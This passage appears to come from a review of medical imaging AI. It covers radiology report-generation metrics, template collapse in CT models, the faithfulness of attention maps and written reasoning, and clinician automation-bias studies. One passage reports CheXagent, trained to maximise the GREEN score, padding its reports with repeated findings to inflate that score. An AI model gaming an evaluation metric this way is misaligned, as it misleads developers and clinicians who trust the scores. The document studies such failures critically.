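A metric that ranks existing reports fairly well can fail once developers train a model to maximise it. Hein and colleagues had CheXagent write four reports for each training X-ray and used the GREEN metric to pick the best and worst. They then trained the model to make the best report more likely and the worst less likely.

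With the settings that gave the highest GREEN score, the average report grew from 56 words to 140, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58. Most of the added text was repetition, which probably raised the score because GREEN can count a repeated finding as several matches. Draft A has one matched finding and one error, for a score of 0.5. If it described the normal heart three times and the judge counted each mention, the score would be 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Corbière and colleagues confirmed the weakness by pasting a second copy of each ReXVal candidate after the first, which raised the average GREEN score by 0.08. The same change hardly affected RadMatch scores, because RadMatch counts errors, not matches.

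Hein and colleagues corrected for this by dividing GREEN by the draft's length relative to the reference whenever the draft was longer. When they chose the settings by this corrected score, the average length fell to 69 words. The training still raised the model's average CheXbert score from 47.9 to 51.4, so it did more than add padding. But training on BERTScore, a general measure of similarity in meaning, raised it more, to 53.7, even though BERTScore ranks reports less well than GREEN does.

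### The same report for many patients

CT scans make the language prior harder to overcome, because an abnormality may occupy a tiny part of a large volume and public collections of scans with reports are smaller. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators on chest scans from CT-RATE, a public collection of 25,678 studies. The models wrote fluent reports that were nearly the same for many patients, which the paper calls "template collapse".

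The measure of accuracy was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for 18 findings, so rare findings count as much as common ones.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Macro-F1 | Share of rare findings reported | Share of common findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 0.38 | 0.19 | 4% | 21% |
| HULU-Med | 0.34 | 0.19 | 6% | 30% |
| Reg2RG | 0.25 | 0.19 | 9% | 20% |
| SAMF | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0% | 19% |

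SAMF had the highest word overlap of the four but reported none of the rare findings. CT-CHAT gave 28.9% of patients the same normal report, while the radiologists' most common report covered 0.8%.

A further experiment suggests that the writing stage is the bottleneck. The team tried three image encoders of increasing quality. A simple classifier on the encoder's output improved from a macro-F1 of 0.385 to 0.512, so the better encoders supplied more information about disease, but a conventional report generator built on the same encoders stayed between 0.18 and 0.19. In another of the team's set-ups, a generator with the best encoder reached 0.294, still far below the classifier.

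### Models against one fixed normal report

Template collapse suggests a simple baseline, which is to give every patient the same normal report. Corbière and colleagues used this baseline in an audit of 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models on seven public datasets. For each dataset, they built a normal report from the most common normal wording in its training reports, and they used RadMatch to count significant errors. Like the average outline that Arun and colleagues used to test attention maps, the fixed report does not depend on the patient's images. It is also realistic, because many radiologists start from a normal template and edit it.

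The table shows the average number of significant errors per report on 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies.

| Report | Findings missed or contradicted | Unsupported or misstated claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-2 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| CheXOne | 1.48 | 0.78 | 2.27 |
| MAIRA-2 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
| Fixed normal report | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| MedGemma 27B (last of 10) | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 |

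Three of the ten models beat the fixed report, and the other seven did worse than it. CheXagent-2 and MAIRA-2 had been trained on other MIMIC-CXR reports, so for them this was an internal test. On IU-Xray, a collection of mostly normal films, no model was significantly better than the fixed report. Across all three X-ray datasets, models beat it in 6 of 30 comparisons.

The CT models did much worse. In 41 comparisons on four datasets, they beat the fixed report twice, tied once and lost 38 times. Both wins were on CT-RATE, where NV-Reason-CT averaged 1.67 errors and nnFoundationViT 1.91, against 2.11 for the fixed report. No CT model correctly reported more than 38% of the significant findings on any dataset, and the models added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report.

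Some of those claims clearly came from a language prior. The CT model Merlin reported that the uterus had been removed in 84% of one dataset's studies, and in 86% of those whose reference report described a prostate. CT-CHAT reported a partly collapsed lung in 57% of patients whose reference report mentioned one and in 49% of the others. For NV-Reason-CT the figures were 47% and 11%, which shows that a CT model's claims can depend on the scan.

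CT-CHAT's many false claims are hard to reconcile with the normal reports that Maye-Lasserre and colleagues got from it on the same collection. The two teams may have run the model differently, but in both cases its text depended little on the patient.

Most of this would not have shown up in the older metrics. On CT-RATE, BERTScore, ROUGE-L and even GREEN ranked the fixed report above all 11 models. CheXbert ranked it last because the report never mentions a disease.

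The comparison depends on treating a missed finding and a false one as equally bad. The fixed report makes almost no false claims but misses nearly every disease, so nobody could use it unedited. If a false claim counted half as much as a missed finding, only seven of the 41 CT runs would beat the fixed report. If it counted a quarter as much, only 13 would.

The audit also assumes that the reference report is complete. RadMatch treats a disease that the radiologist didn't mention as absent, but radiologists leave out things they can see, as the review of enlarged hearts in MIMIC-CXR showed. Some "unsupported" claims may therefore be true, though omissions can't explain others, such as a hysterectomy reported in a patient with a prostate. Corbière and colleagues calculated how many unsupported claims would have to stop counting as errors for the best model on each dataset to tie with the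 fixed report. The figure was 43% on one CT dataset and 69% on another. On a third dataset, where the best model was already level, 3% would be enough.

Most of the team works for Raidium, a Paris company that develops radiology AI, and several members worked on Jolia, one of the audited models. Jolia did worse than the fixed report on both sets of abdominal scans, so the audit doesn't seem to have favoured it. The team also says that a draft with fewer errors than a template doesn't necessarily save a radiologist time, and that showing it does would require a study with readers.

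### Detecting first and writing second

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues propose a remedy, CLarGen, that uses separate models to detect findings and write the report. A classifier estimates the probability of each of the 18 findings. A search program then retrieves five reports on other patients that match the scan and the predicted findings. Finally, a medical language model, without further training, writes the report from the list of findings and these examples.

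Macro-F1 rose to 0.486, and CLarGen reported rare findings about as often as common ones (63% and 62%). Its ROUGE-L was 0.30, well below CT-CHAT's, so a developer who chose by word overlap would have rejected it. It also raised more false alarms than CT-CHAT. Averaged over the 18 findings, 41% of its positive findings were correct, compared with 49% of CT-CHAT's.

The comparison somewhat favours CLarGen, because its classifier was trained on the same 18 findings that the test counts. For any other finding, the language model can draw only on reports about other patients. Separating the stages also doesn't remove shortcuts in the classifier. If the classifier recognises a collapsed lung by the drain used to treat it, the report will repeat its mistakes. But researchers can test a separate classifier's scores with the methods developed for classifiers, such as comparing results for patients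 with and without a drain.

### Subtracting what the model would write anyway

Srivastava and colleagues at the University at Buffalo try to remove the language prior while the model writes. Their method divides the report into eight parts, such as the heart and the lungs, and the model writes each one without access to the others, so mentioning an enlarged heart in one part can't prompt it to report edema in another.

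The second step is contrastive decoding. For each new word, the model calculates one set of probabilities from the full X-ray and another from a copy with the relevant region masked. With the team's settings, the program picks the word with the highest value of

$$2\log P_{\text{full}} - \log P_{\text{masked}}$$

considering only words that were fairly likely with the full X-ray. Suppose "edema" has a probability of 0.50 with the full film and 0.45 with the lungs masked, while "clear" has 0.40 and 0.10 (invented numbers). Ordinary decoding picks "edema". The contrast gives "edema" 0.50²/0.45 = 0.56 and "clear" 0.40²/0.10 = 1.60, before taking logarithms, so the program picks "clear". The model would have written "edema" almost as readily without seeing the lungs.

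The method scored higher than LLaVA-Rad, MAIRA-2 and other generators on both wording and clinical accuracy. However, the masks in the test came from areas that radiologists had marked or looked at on the same X-rays. A hospital wouldn't have this information for an unread X-ray, so another program would have to draw the masks, probably less well. Masks can also change a model's output by themselves, as Jain and colleagues found with photographs.

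Page (2026), writing for the university, reports that the researchers also acknowledge that the method is slow because it makes several passes for every word, and that the language model used to reformat the training reports may have introduced errors.

### Scoring a draft without a reference report

A hospital that uses a report generator has no reference report to check the draft against, because the draft is meant to save the radiologist from writing one. Schwartz and colleagues designed RadRef for this situation, and it compares the draft with what another vision-language model, MedGemma-27B, finds in the X-ray.

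For each of 69 findings, the program asks MedGemma whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. If p and a are the probabilities of answering yes to the two questions, the estimated chance that the finding is present is

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p + 1 - a)$$

A model that says yes to everything gets an estimate of 0.5, meaning "don't know". Five free-form descriptions of the X-ray by a second model can raise the estimate, I. A draft then scores I − 0.75 if it asserts the finding, 0.25 − I if it denies it, and zero if it doesn't mention it. If I is 0.02 for a pneumothorax, the reference sentence with "no" scores 0.23, and draft A, which asserts a pneumothorax, scores −0.73. The full score gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the scan and to those with a more certain estimate.

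On ReXVal, RadRef ranked 73.1% of pairs of reports on the same X-ray in the same order as the radiologists, almost the same as GREEN (73.9%), which needs a reference report. RadRef's figure excludes ties, and it gave different scores to only 62% of the pairs. Agreement fell clearly when the researchers scored each report against another patient's X-ray, so the score depends on the image. For each of 100 new studies, two radiologists marked errors in one generated report and in the original radiologist's report. RadRef favoured the same report as they did in 63% of the studies.

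RadRef can detect a disease that both the draft and the radiologist omitted, which comparison with a reference report cannot. But it does not assess side, severity or change over time, and all the tests used MIMIC-CXR. It also depends on MedGemma, which may have shortcuts of its own. If MedGemma and the generator both treat a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung, RadRef will reward the false finding. Training a generator to maximise the score would make this worse, because the generator could learn MedGemma's mistakes, as CheXagent learned to repeat itself.

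## Attention maps in models that write text

Developers also draw attention maps for models that answer questions or write reports. They can draw these maps from the attention weights that the model's transformer calculates for every word it writes. Mall and colleagues, for example, describe such maps for Harrison.Rad 1.5. The same three questions apply to these maps as to a classifier's Grad-CAM map, beginning with whether the map tracks what the model used.

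### From attention weights to a coloured overlay

MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model from Google, turns an X-ray into 256 image tokens, one for each cell of a 16 by 16 grid. The tokens of the question join them, and everything passes through 34 layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. When the model is about to write a word, each head gives every earlier token j a weight:

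$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here q is a list of d numbers that the head calculates from the current position in the text, and k_j is a similar list for token j. The weights a_j add up to 1. The head multiplies the information v_j from each token by its weight a_j and passes on the sum.

To draw an attention map, a program takes the attention weights for one word, discards those on text tokens and averages the rest over the heads and often over several layers. It then arranges the averages in a grid and stretches the grid over the image. Each word can have its own map, so a report can have as many maps as it has words. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes this procedure for skin photographs, with one map for the word that names the diagnosis and another for the whole response.

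An attention weight measures how much a head draws on a token, but not how much the token's information changes the answer. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a letter in the corner of the image and 0.1 on the edge of the lung. If the score for "yes" rises by 0.1 per unit of weight on the letter and by 3 per unit of weight on the lung edge, the letter adds 0.06 to the score and the lung edge adds 0.3. The map shows the letter six times as brightly as the lung edge, although the lung edge contributes five times as much to the score.

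Averaging can also hide an unusual head. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) found a head in an image transformer that concentrated on the corners of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays. On one film with "D CLINO" in the top left corner, the head put 34.6% of its weight on that patch, 68 times what the patch would get if the weight were spread evenly. If the network had 144 heads and the others spread their weight evenly, the patch's average would be only about one and a half times an even share, and nobody would notice the text on the map. Someone who looked at that head alone would notice it, but would still need to remove the text to learn whether it affected the diagnosis.

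Discarding the text tokens also loses information. If the token for "effusion" in the question already contains information from the lower lungs, the model can use that token to write its answer, and the map will not show the lungs. A method called attention rollout tries to recover such indirect routes by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. Rescaling the colours so that the highest value is always red makes the map look equally vivid whether the image received 60% of the weight or 3%.

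Mall and colleagues report that their maps highlight different parts of the same X-ray for questions about a pneumothorax and about rib fractures. Maps should at least do this, but a model could produce the same result by associating the word "rib" with the ribs, whether or not one is broken. Mall and colleagues also caution that the maps do not outline disease.

### Models trained to output a box

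MAIRA-2, a report generator from Microsoft, can follow a finding with the coordinates of a box that marks it on the image. It learned to do this from reports with boxes, and training penalises a wrong coordinate much as it penalises a wrong word. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) lists CheXagent and RadVLM as other chest X-ray models whose training included boxes. Suitable data are scarce because someone has to mark every finding by hand, as radiologists did for the 4,555 X-rays of PadChest-GR, a collection from Alicante.

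A box around a finding is easier to check than a coloured area on an attention map, because a radiologist can look inside the box and see whether the finding is there. The box shows where the model places the finding, but that region may not be what led the model to write it. El Español's *Inteligencia artificial contra el error humano* (2026) nevertheless presents the link between sentence and region as a reliable way to trace each finding.

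*CURE* (2026) shows that a model's text and the boxes it draws on an image can be only loosely connected. When given the name of an anatomical region, such as "left clavicle", MAIRA-2 frequently repeated the name with box coordinates and no description. This mode of MAIRA-2 is designed to do this, but it means that the model can supply a box for words it did not choose.

General models also give locations when asked. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, did well on findings with a fixed position in the body and struggled with those that can occur in many places. We would expect this from a model that relies partly on knowing where diseases usually are. MedGemma did worst on every finding.

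Training a model on where radiologists attend may not change which evidence it uses. *CheXthought* (2026) compared a model trained on radiologists' written reasoning with one also trained on the places they had attended to. On 300 new X-rays, the average correlation between Grad-CAM maps and the radiologists' attention was 0.083 for the first model and −0.004 for the second. Either both models used the same evidence, or Grad-CAM did not show the difference.

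### Hiding each of 256 patches

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) tested attention maps against each model's behaviour. The study used MedGemma-4B as released and two versions with extra training that made its answers more consistent when a question was reworded. The extra training changed five layers in one version and all 34 in the other. The study also tested LLaVA-Rad, CheXagent and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B, with two X-ray classifiers for comparison.

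They began with 637 PadChest films on which radiologists had drawn boxes. For each film, they kept the top tenth of the attention map and measured how well it covered the radiologists' box. They repeated the measurement with three control boxes, which were the true box shifted, a box far away and a box of random size. For the released MedGemma, coverage was 0.037 for the true box, 0.042 for the shifted box, 0.052 for the distant box and 0.048 for the random-sized box. The map therefore covered the disease no better than it covered an arbitrary part of the film. Results were similar for the retrained versions and for other choices of layers.

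For the main test, they replaced one patch of the X-ray at a time with plain grey and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. After 256 repetitions, they had a grid showing which patches affected the answer. They compared this grid with the attention map using a rank correlation. (Qwen3-VL used an 8 by 8 grid to save memory.)

| Model | Correlation of attention with the effect of hiding | Share of attention inside the radiologists' box | Share of the hiding effect inside the box |
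|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, as released | −0.098 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers retrained | −0.050 | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-Rad | +0.137 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

The negative correlations are statistically clear but so small that the map gives almost no information about which patches matter. It does not reliably mark the wrong ones. On a second collection, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of +0.053 to +0.061, so even the sign depends on the data. Qwen3-VL has the most misleading figures in the table, because about a fifth of its attention was inside the radiologists' box, but the patches there accounted for only 3% of the effect of hiding patches.

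LLaVA-Rad's positive correlation doesn't show that the model relied on the image. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, and hiding patches barely changed its scores. A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so it can be positive even when they are all close to zero. LLaVA-Rad was built to write reports, but these were yes-or-no questions, so the result doesn't show that its reports depend as little on the image.

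The patch test may give little importance to evidence that the model uses, because a finding such as fluid around a lung can cover many patches, and hiding one leaves the rest in view. Grey squares can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the disease. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and never got a positive correlation, which answers the objection about grey squares but not the one about findings that cover many patches.

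CheXagent doesn't give access to the attention weights the team needed, so they hid the radiologists' whole box and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. On VinDr-CXR, it was 0.568 when they covered the regions with grey and 0.692 when they blurred them. The team suggests that CheXagent's answers depend on the marked region when the boxes match the annotation style in its training data. The collections may also differ in their findings and box sizes, either of which could change the result.

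This version of the test works better for large abnormalities, but a failure is still hard to interpret. Lotfinia and colleagues found that radiologists, too, often still answer correctly when the marked region is hidden.

### Are classifiers' maps any better?

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that attention maps for vision-language models fail tests that the two classifiers pass, which would mean that the maps are at fault, not the tests. They state this conclusion more firmly than their figures support.

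They scored the maps on 643 CheXlocalize cases by the share of each map inside the radiologists' outline. The highest share for a vision-language model was 21.4%, from the MedGemma with all layers retrained, and the DenseNet classifier's Grad-CAM map had 20.9%. Any soft-edged map will spill over a small outline, so a low share is not specific to models that write text.

The models differ more in the hit rate of each map's highest point. It was 37.5% for the DenseNet, 7.2% for the attention weights of the released MedGemma and almost zero for Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-Rad. But it was 42.9% for the fully retrained MedGemma, and about 40% to 51% for the three MedGemma versions when the team multiplied the attention weights by gradients. The results with gradients are the fairer comparison because Grad-CAM also uses gradients.

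The team also compared the maps with shuffled outlines to see how much of each score depended on the particular patient. They report that both classifiers gained more over this baseline than the vision-language models did, but the paper's table is inconsistent with this claim for the DenseNet. The DenseNet's hit rate was 12.5 points above the baseline. For the MedGemma with five retrained layers, the gain was 12.0 points with attention weights and 17.1 with the gradient-weighted map. In area under the precision-recall curve, the DenseNet gained 0.074 over the baseline and the same MedGemma gained 0.107.

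The table of correlations between maps and hidden patches includes no classifier, so it is hard to know how high a correlation a good map would reach on this test. Other classifiers' maps point to disease more often. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the highest point on a DenseNet's map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings on CheXpert. The figure was 88.8% for radiologists but only 38.1% for a vision transformer.

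In the models tested, attention weights barely track what changes the answer. The claim that classifiers' maps are much better is unproven.

Attention may still influence the answers. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* found that eight medical models often did not ground their answers in the relevant region of the image, although earlier work found that such models can do so on everyday photographs. Adjusting the attention weights while a model was answering improved its accuracy on six benchmarks. Changing the weights can therefore change the answer, but this does not show that an average of the existing weights explains it.

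### A template of where disease usually is

An attention map can also highlight a disease because diseases tend to appear in particular places. Arun and colleagues showed this for classifiers by using their average outline as a baseline. A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad has applied a similar baseline to models that write text. Its study, accepted for the MICCAI 2026 conference, covered MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5.

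MAIRA-2's maps overlapped most with radiologists' markings, followed by MedGemma's, according to a Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*. On typical cases, though, the models' maps were no more accurate than anatomical templates built from averaged data. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the finding in a way that depended on the image only in unusual cases, where the finding was far from its average position.

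The result on typical cases is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. A case is typical when the disease is where the template puts it, so even a perfect map could beat the template only by a little. Unusual cases, where the disease is elsewhere, are more informative, but the template is also easy to beat on them. Together, the results suggest that two of the models use the image to some extent, and that an average overlap score can't show how much because most of the cases in it are typical.

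Two radiologists also judged maps in a study of 124 cases. The New Indian Express reports that they preferred MedGemma's maps to MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's ranked higher on overlap. The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful than a tight one because a radiologist may also want to see the area around an abnormality. With only two radiologists, the preference could be personal. Neither ranking shows whether the maps reflect what the models used.

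The team also found that removing diagnostic information made the maps less accurate. The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the map. That is possible, but a person asked to mark an abnormality would also do worse without being told which one to look for.

### MedFocus

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, first collected cases in which they knew which part of the image the model had used to answer. They asked six open models whether a finding was present on films where radiologists had drawn a box around it, and kept the correct answers. They then used an image generator to remove the finding from the box, and kept a case only if the answer changed. Finally, they edited everything outside the box and kept the case only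 if the answer stayed the same.

This left 1,880 cases for models that answered directly. By this standard, 2.3% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B were both correct and grounded, compared with 4.9% from Lingshu-7B, a medical model based on it. These figures probably underestimate grounding, because an answer also fails if the generator removes the disease badly or changes something else in the image.

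The researchers then tested 11 existing ways of finding the evidence and their own method, MedFocus. MedFocus maps 11 anatomical regions, such as the heart and each lung, from a reference X-ray onto the patient's film. It blacks out a box around each region, or around a group such as both lungs, and measures how much less likely the model's original words become:

$$\Delta = \sum_t \max\big(0,\ \log p_t^{\text{full}} - \log p_t^{\text{masked}}\big)$$

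Here p_t is the probability of the t-th token the model wrote. MedFocus returns the region with the largest Δ as the explanation, unless e^(−Δ) for that region is 0.75 or above. In that case, it reports that no region was responsible and returns the whole image. For example, if the probability of a one-word answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, e^(−Δ) is 0.33 and MedFocus returns the region, but if the probability falls only to 0.8, e^(−Δ) is 0.89 and MedFocus returns the whole image.

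The table shows the average intersection over union with the radiologists' boxes, in percent.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Asking the model where the evidence is | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Attention heads | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Hiding parts of the image | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
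| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Attention weighted by gradients covered at least 99.9% of the boxes' area, which means it marked nearly the whole image. Its scores are therefore close to those of a box drawn around the entire X-ray. On ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, none of the other existing methods did better. Tuning the thresholds helped the three methods with tuned results in the paper, but they stayed well below MedFocus.

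MedFocus has two advantages in this test. ImaGenome's boxes surround anatomical regions, and MedFocus takes its 11 regions from ImaGenome, so its output resembles the boxes it is scored against. On VinDr-CXR, where the boxes are much smaller, it barely outperforms hiding parts of the image. The second advantage is that the benchmark's cases were chosen by changing images and checking how the model's answer changed, which is also how MedFocus works.

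An explanation based on changing the image is better evidence than one based on attention weights, but MedFocus can only name regions on its list. It can identify the left lung as the source of a pneumothorax report but can't show whether the model used the collapsed lung or the chest drain. It would also never name a marker that lies outside all the regions.

### Boxes and reasons written after the fact

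A model writes its tokens in order, and each token depends on those before it. If a box's coordinates follow the words "small left pleural effusion", the model can put the box at the base of the left lung from the words alone, because such fluid usually collects there. Writing the box first wouldn't solve the problem, since the model could still write the sentence from its language prior.

To test whether the box depends on the image, researchers can keep the sentence fixed and supply a film that shows the same finding in a different place. The box should move to the new location. They can also ask for a box around a finding that the film doesn't show. A model that still draws one where that finding usually appears is relying on the words.

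Researchers need another test to show whether the sentence depends on the boxed area. They edit the finding out of the model's box and have the model write the report again from the beginning. If the sentence depends on that area, the new report should omit the finding, but a report written after a similar edit elsewhere in the image should still include it. Xiong and colleagues used the same test as a filter, but with a radiologist's box. If the box contains both a collapsed lung and a drain, the researchers also have to remove each separately to see which one the sentence depends on.

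A model's written explanations have the same problem as attention maps and are more persuasive. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model that explained its answers by describing X-rays it had never received. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study in which explanations from language models raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong.

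In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) test the reasons a model writes for its answers by changing the prompt or the X-ray and checking whether those reasons mention the effect of the change. For example, they add a remark that another radiologist has proposed a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning mentions only the lungs, the reasoning has left out the remark that changed the answer.

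MedFocus can also be applied to longer answers, but the length of an answer affects the result. Xiong and colleagues report that models depended on some anatomical region more often when they reasoned step by step, and infer that reasoning encourages models to use the anatomy. However, Δ adds up the drop in log-probability over every token. If blacking out a region lowers the probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.3%, e^(−Δ) falls to 0.74 and the region counts as responsible. Longer answers would therefore pass the threshold more often even if reasoning did not make models rely more on the anatomy.

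Researchers could also edit the model's written reasoning, for example by changing "the left lower corner of the lung is blunted" to "the left lower corner of the lung is sharp", and let the model continue. If it still reports fluid, that sentence probably didn't lead to the answer. If the answer changes, the model used the sentence, but it may have written it without using the X-ray. To find out whether it used the X-ray, researchers would have to change the X-ray.

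## Trials and reader studies with clinicians

Hospitals usually expect a doctor to check a model's output, so a shortcut might do little harm if doctors noticed it. Several experiments have tested whether they do by giving clinicians advice the researchers knew was wrong. Clinical trials instead test whether patients do better when their doctors use a model, whatever the model relies on.

### A pneumonia model that was really an age model

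In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each case came with a history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants assessed the first two cases without AI. For the next six, they saw predictions from an ordinary model in three cases and from a deliberately biased model in the other three.

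The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that the team trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia model. It gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another biased model, which linked excess weight to heart failure. About half the participants also saw attention maps. The age model's map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine instead of the lungs.

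| Predictions shown | Accuracy without a map | Accuracy with a map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

These conditions were unusually favourable for an attention map, because it highlighted something the model used that was unrelated to pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. With the biased models, clinicians' accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher with the maps than without them (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may therefore have helped somewhat, but accuracy was still clearly lower than with no AI.

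Most of the loss without maps was in specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diagnoses their patients did not have. Two thirds of the participants did not know that patient demographics could systematically bias AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Telling clinicians about this bias might help, although in a study by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning did not make attention maps more useful to people judging dog-breed classifiers.

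### Right and wrong advice on the same film

In a 2024 paper in Radiology, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University measured how strongly advice sways doctors. They tested 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays and, after reading each one, saw a suggestion from a supposed AI tool, which they could accept, edit or reject. Six of the suggestions, chosen at random for each doctor, were right and two were wrong. Some doctors also saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the suggestion, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease.

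| Suggestion | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a typical film |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The films were the same in both rows, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. One film showed a collapsed left lung. Of the 155 doctors who saw the correct suggestion, 144 diagnosed the collapse, compared with 11 of the 58 who saw a suggestion of pneumonia. Every doctor received advice, so the study can't show how many would have diagnosed the collapse without it.

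Doctors agreed with suggestions faster when they came with a box on the image, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. They did not rate those suggestions as significantly more useful, so doctors' own reports are a poor measure of how much an explanation affects them. Radiologists had drawn the boxes to imitate a good system, so the boxes could not have revealed what a model used.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories with help from a simulated AI. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A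 hospital probably wouldn't tolerate such a high error rate, but a lower one might make readers even less watchful.

### When explanations help

A written explanation of an AI's suggestion can be more persuasive than a map. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who were not specialist radiologists, showing each of them 80 chest X-rays. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time and came with a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, both or neither.

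Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference. But when the model's suggestion was wrong, participants' accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with a map and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants liked the text best. They also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although Kayser and colleagues had made the two equally accurate.

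Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. A map that looked wrong helped participants spot a wrong suggestion. Participants did 4.9 points worse than with no explanation when a poor map accompanied a right suggestion or a good map accompanied a wrong one. A shortcut can easily produce a good map with a wrong suggestion, for example when a drain remains after the lung has re-expanded and the map is red over that part of the chest.

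Other studies have found benefits from explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, but the group with explanations raised fewer false alarms, with a specificity of about 77% compared with 68%. In one study covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain MRI rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and only to 88.5% when they also saw attention maps. The reviewers rated just eight of the studies they covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

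Explanations can therefore help people use an ordinary model. The Michigan experiment is the more relevant one for shortcuts, because its models had them.

### When the model says nothing

If clinicians can't spot wrong predictions, software could hide the doubtful ones. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so their filter was far better than any hospital could build. When a prediction was hidden, clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them.

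The table covers only the diagnoses whose predictions the filter would hide, about 89% of which were wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The first two rows confirm the main finding of the 2023 study, that clinicians perform worse when they see wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the disease was absent, even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected comparisons with them. The comparison between the second and third rows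 doesn't have this problem, because clinicians were randomly assigned to one or the other.

Radiologists seem to make a similar mistake with mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (July 2026) describes a University of Nottingham study in which 10 readers examined 60 cases on their own and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. With the tool, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the 14 cancers it had missed. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 cases where it had marked something harmless. They apparently dismissed many false marks but took the lack of a mark as reassurance.

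The team had filled the test set with the tool's mistakes, so these figures don't show whether the tool does more harm than good. It may have helped readers with the 26 cancers it marked correctly. Measuring its overall effect requires an ordinary mix of patients.

### The MASAI trial

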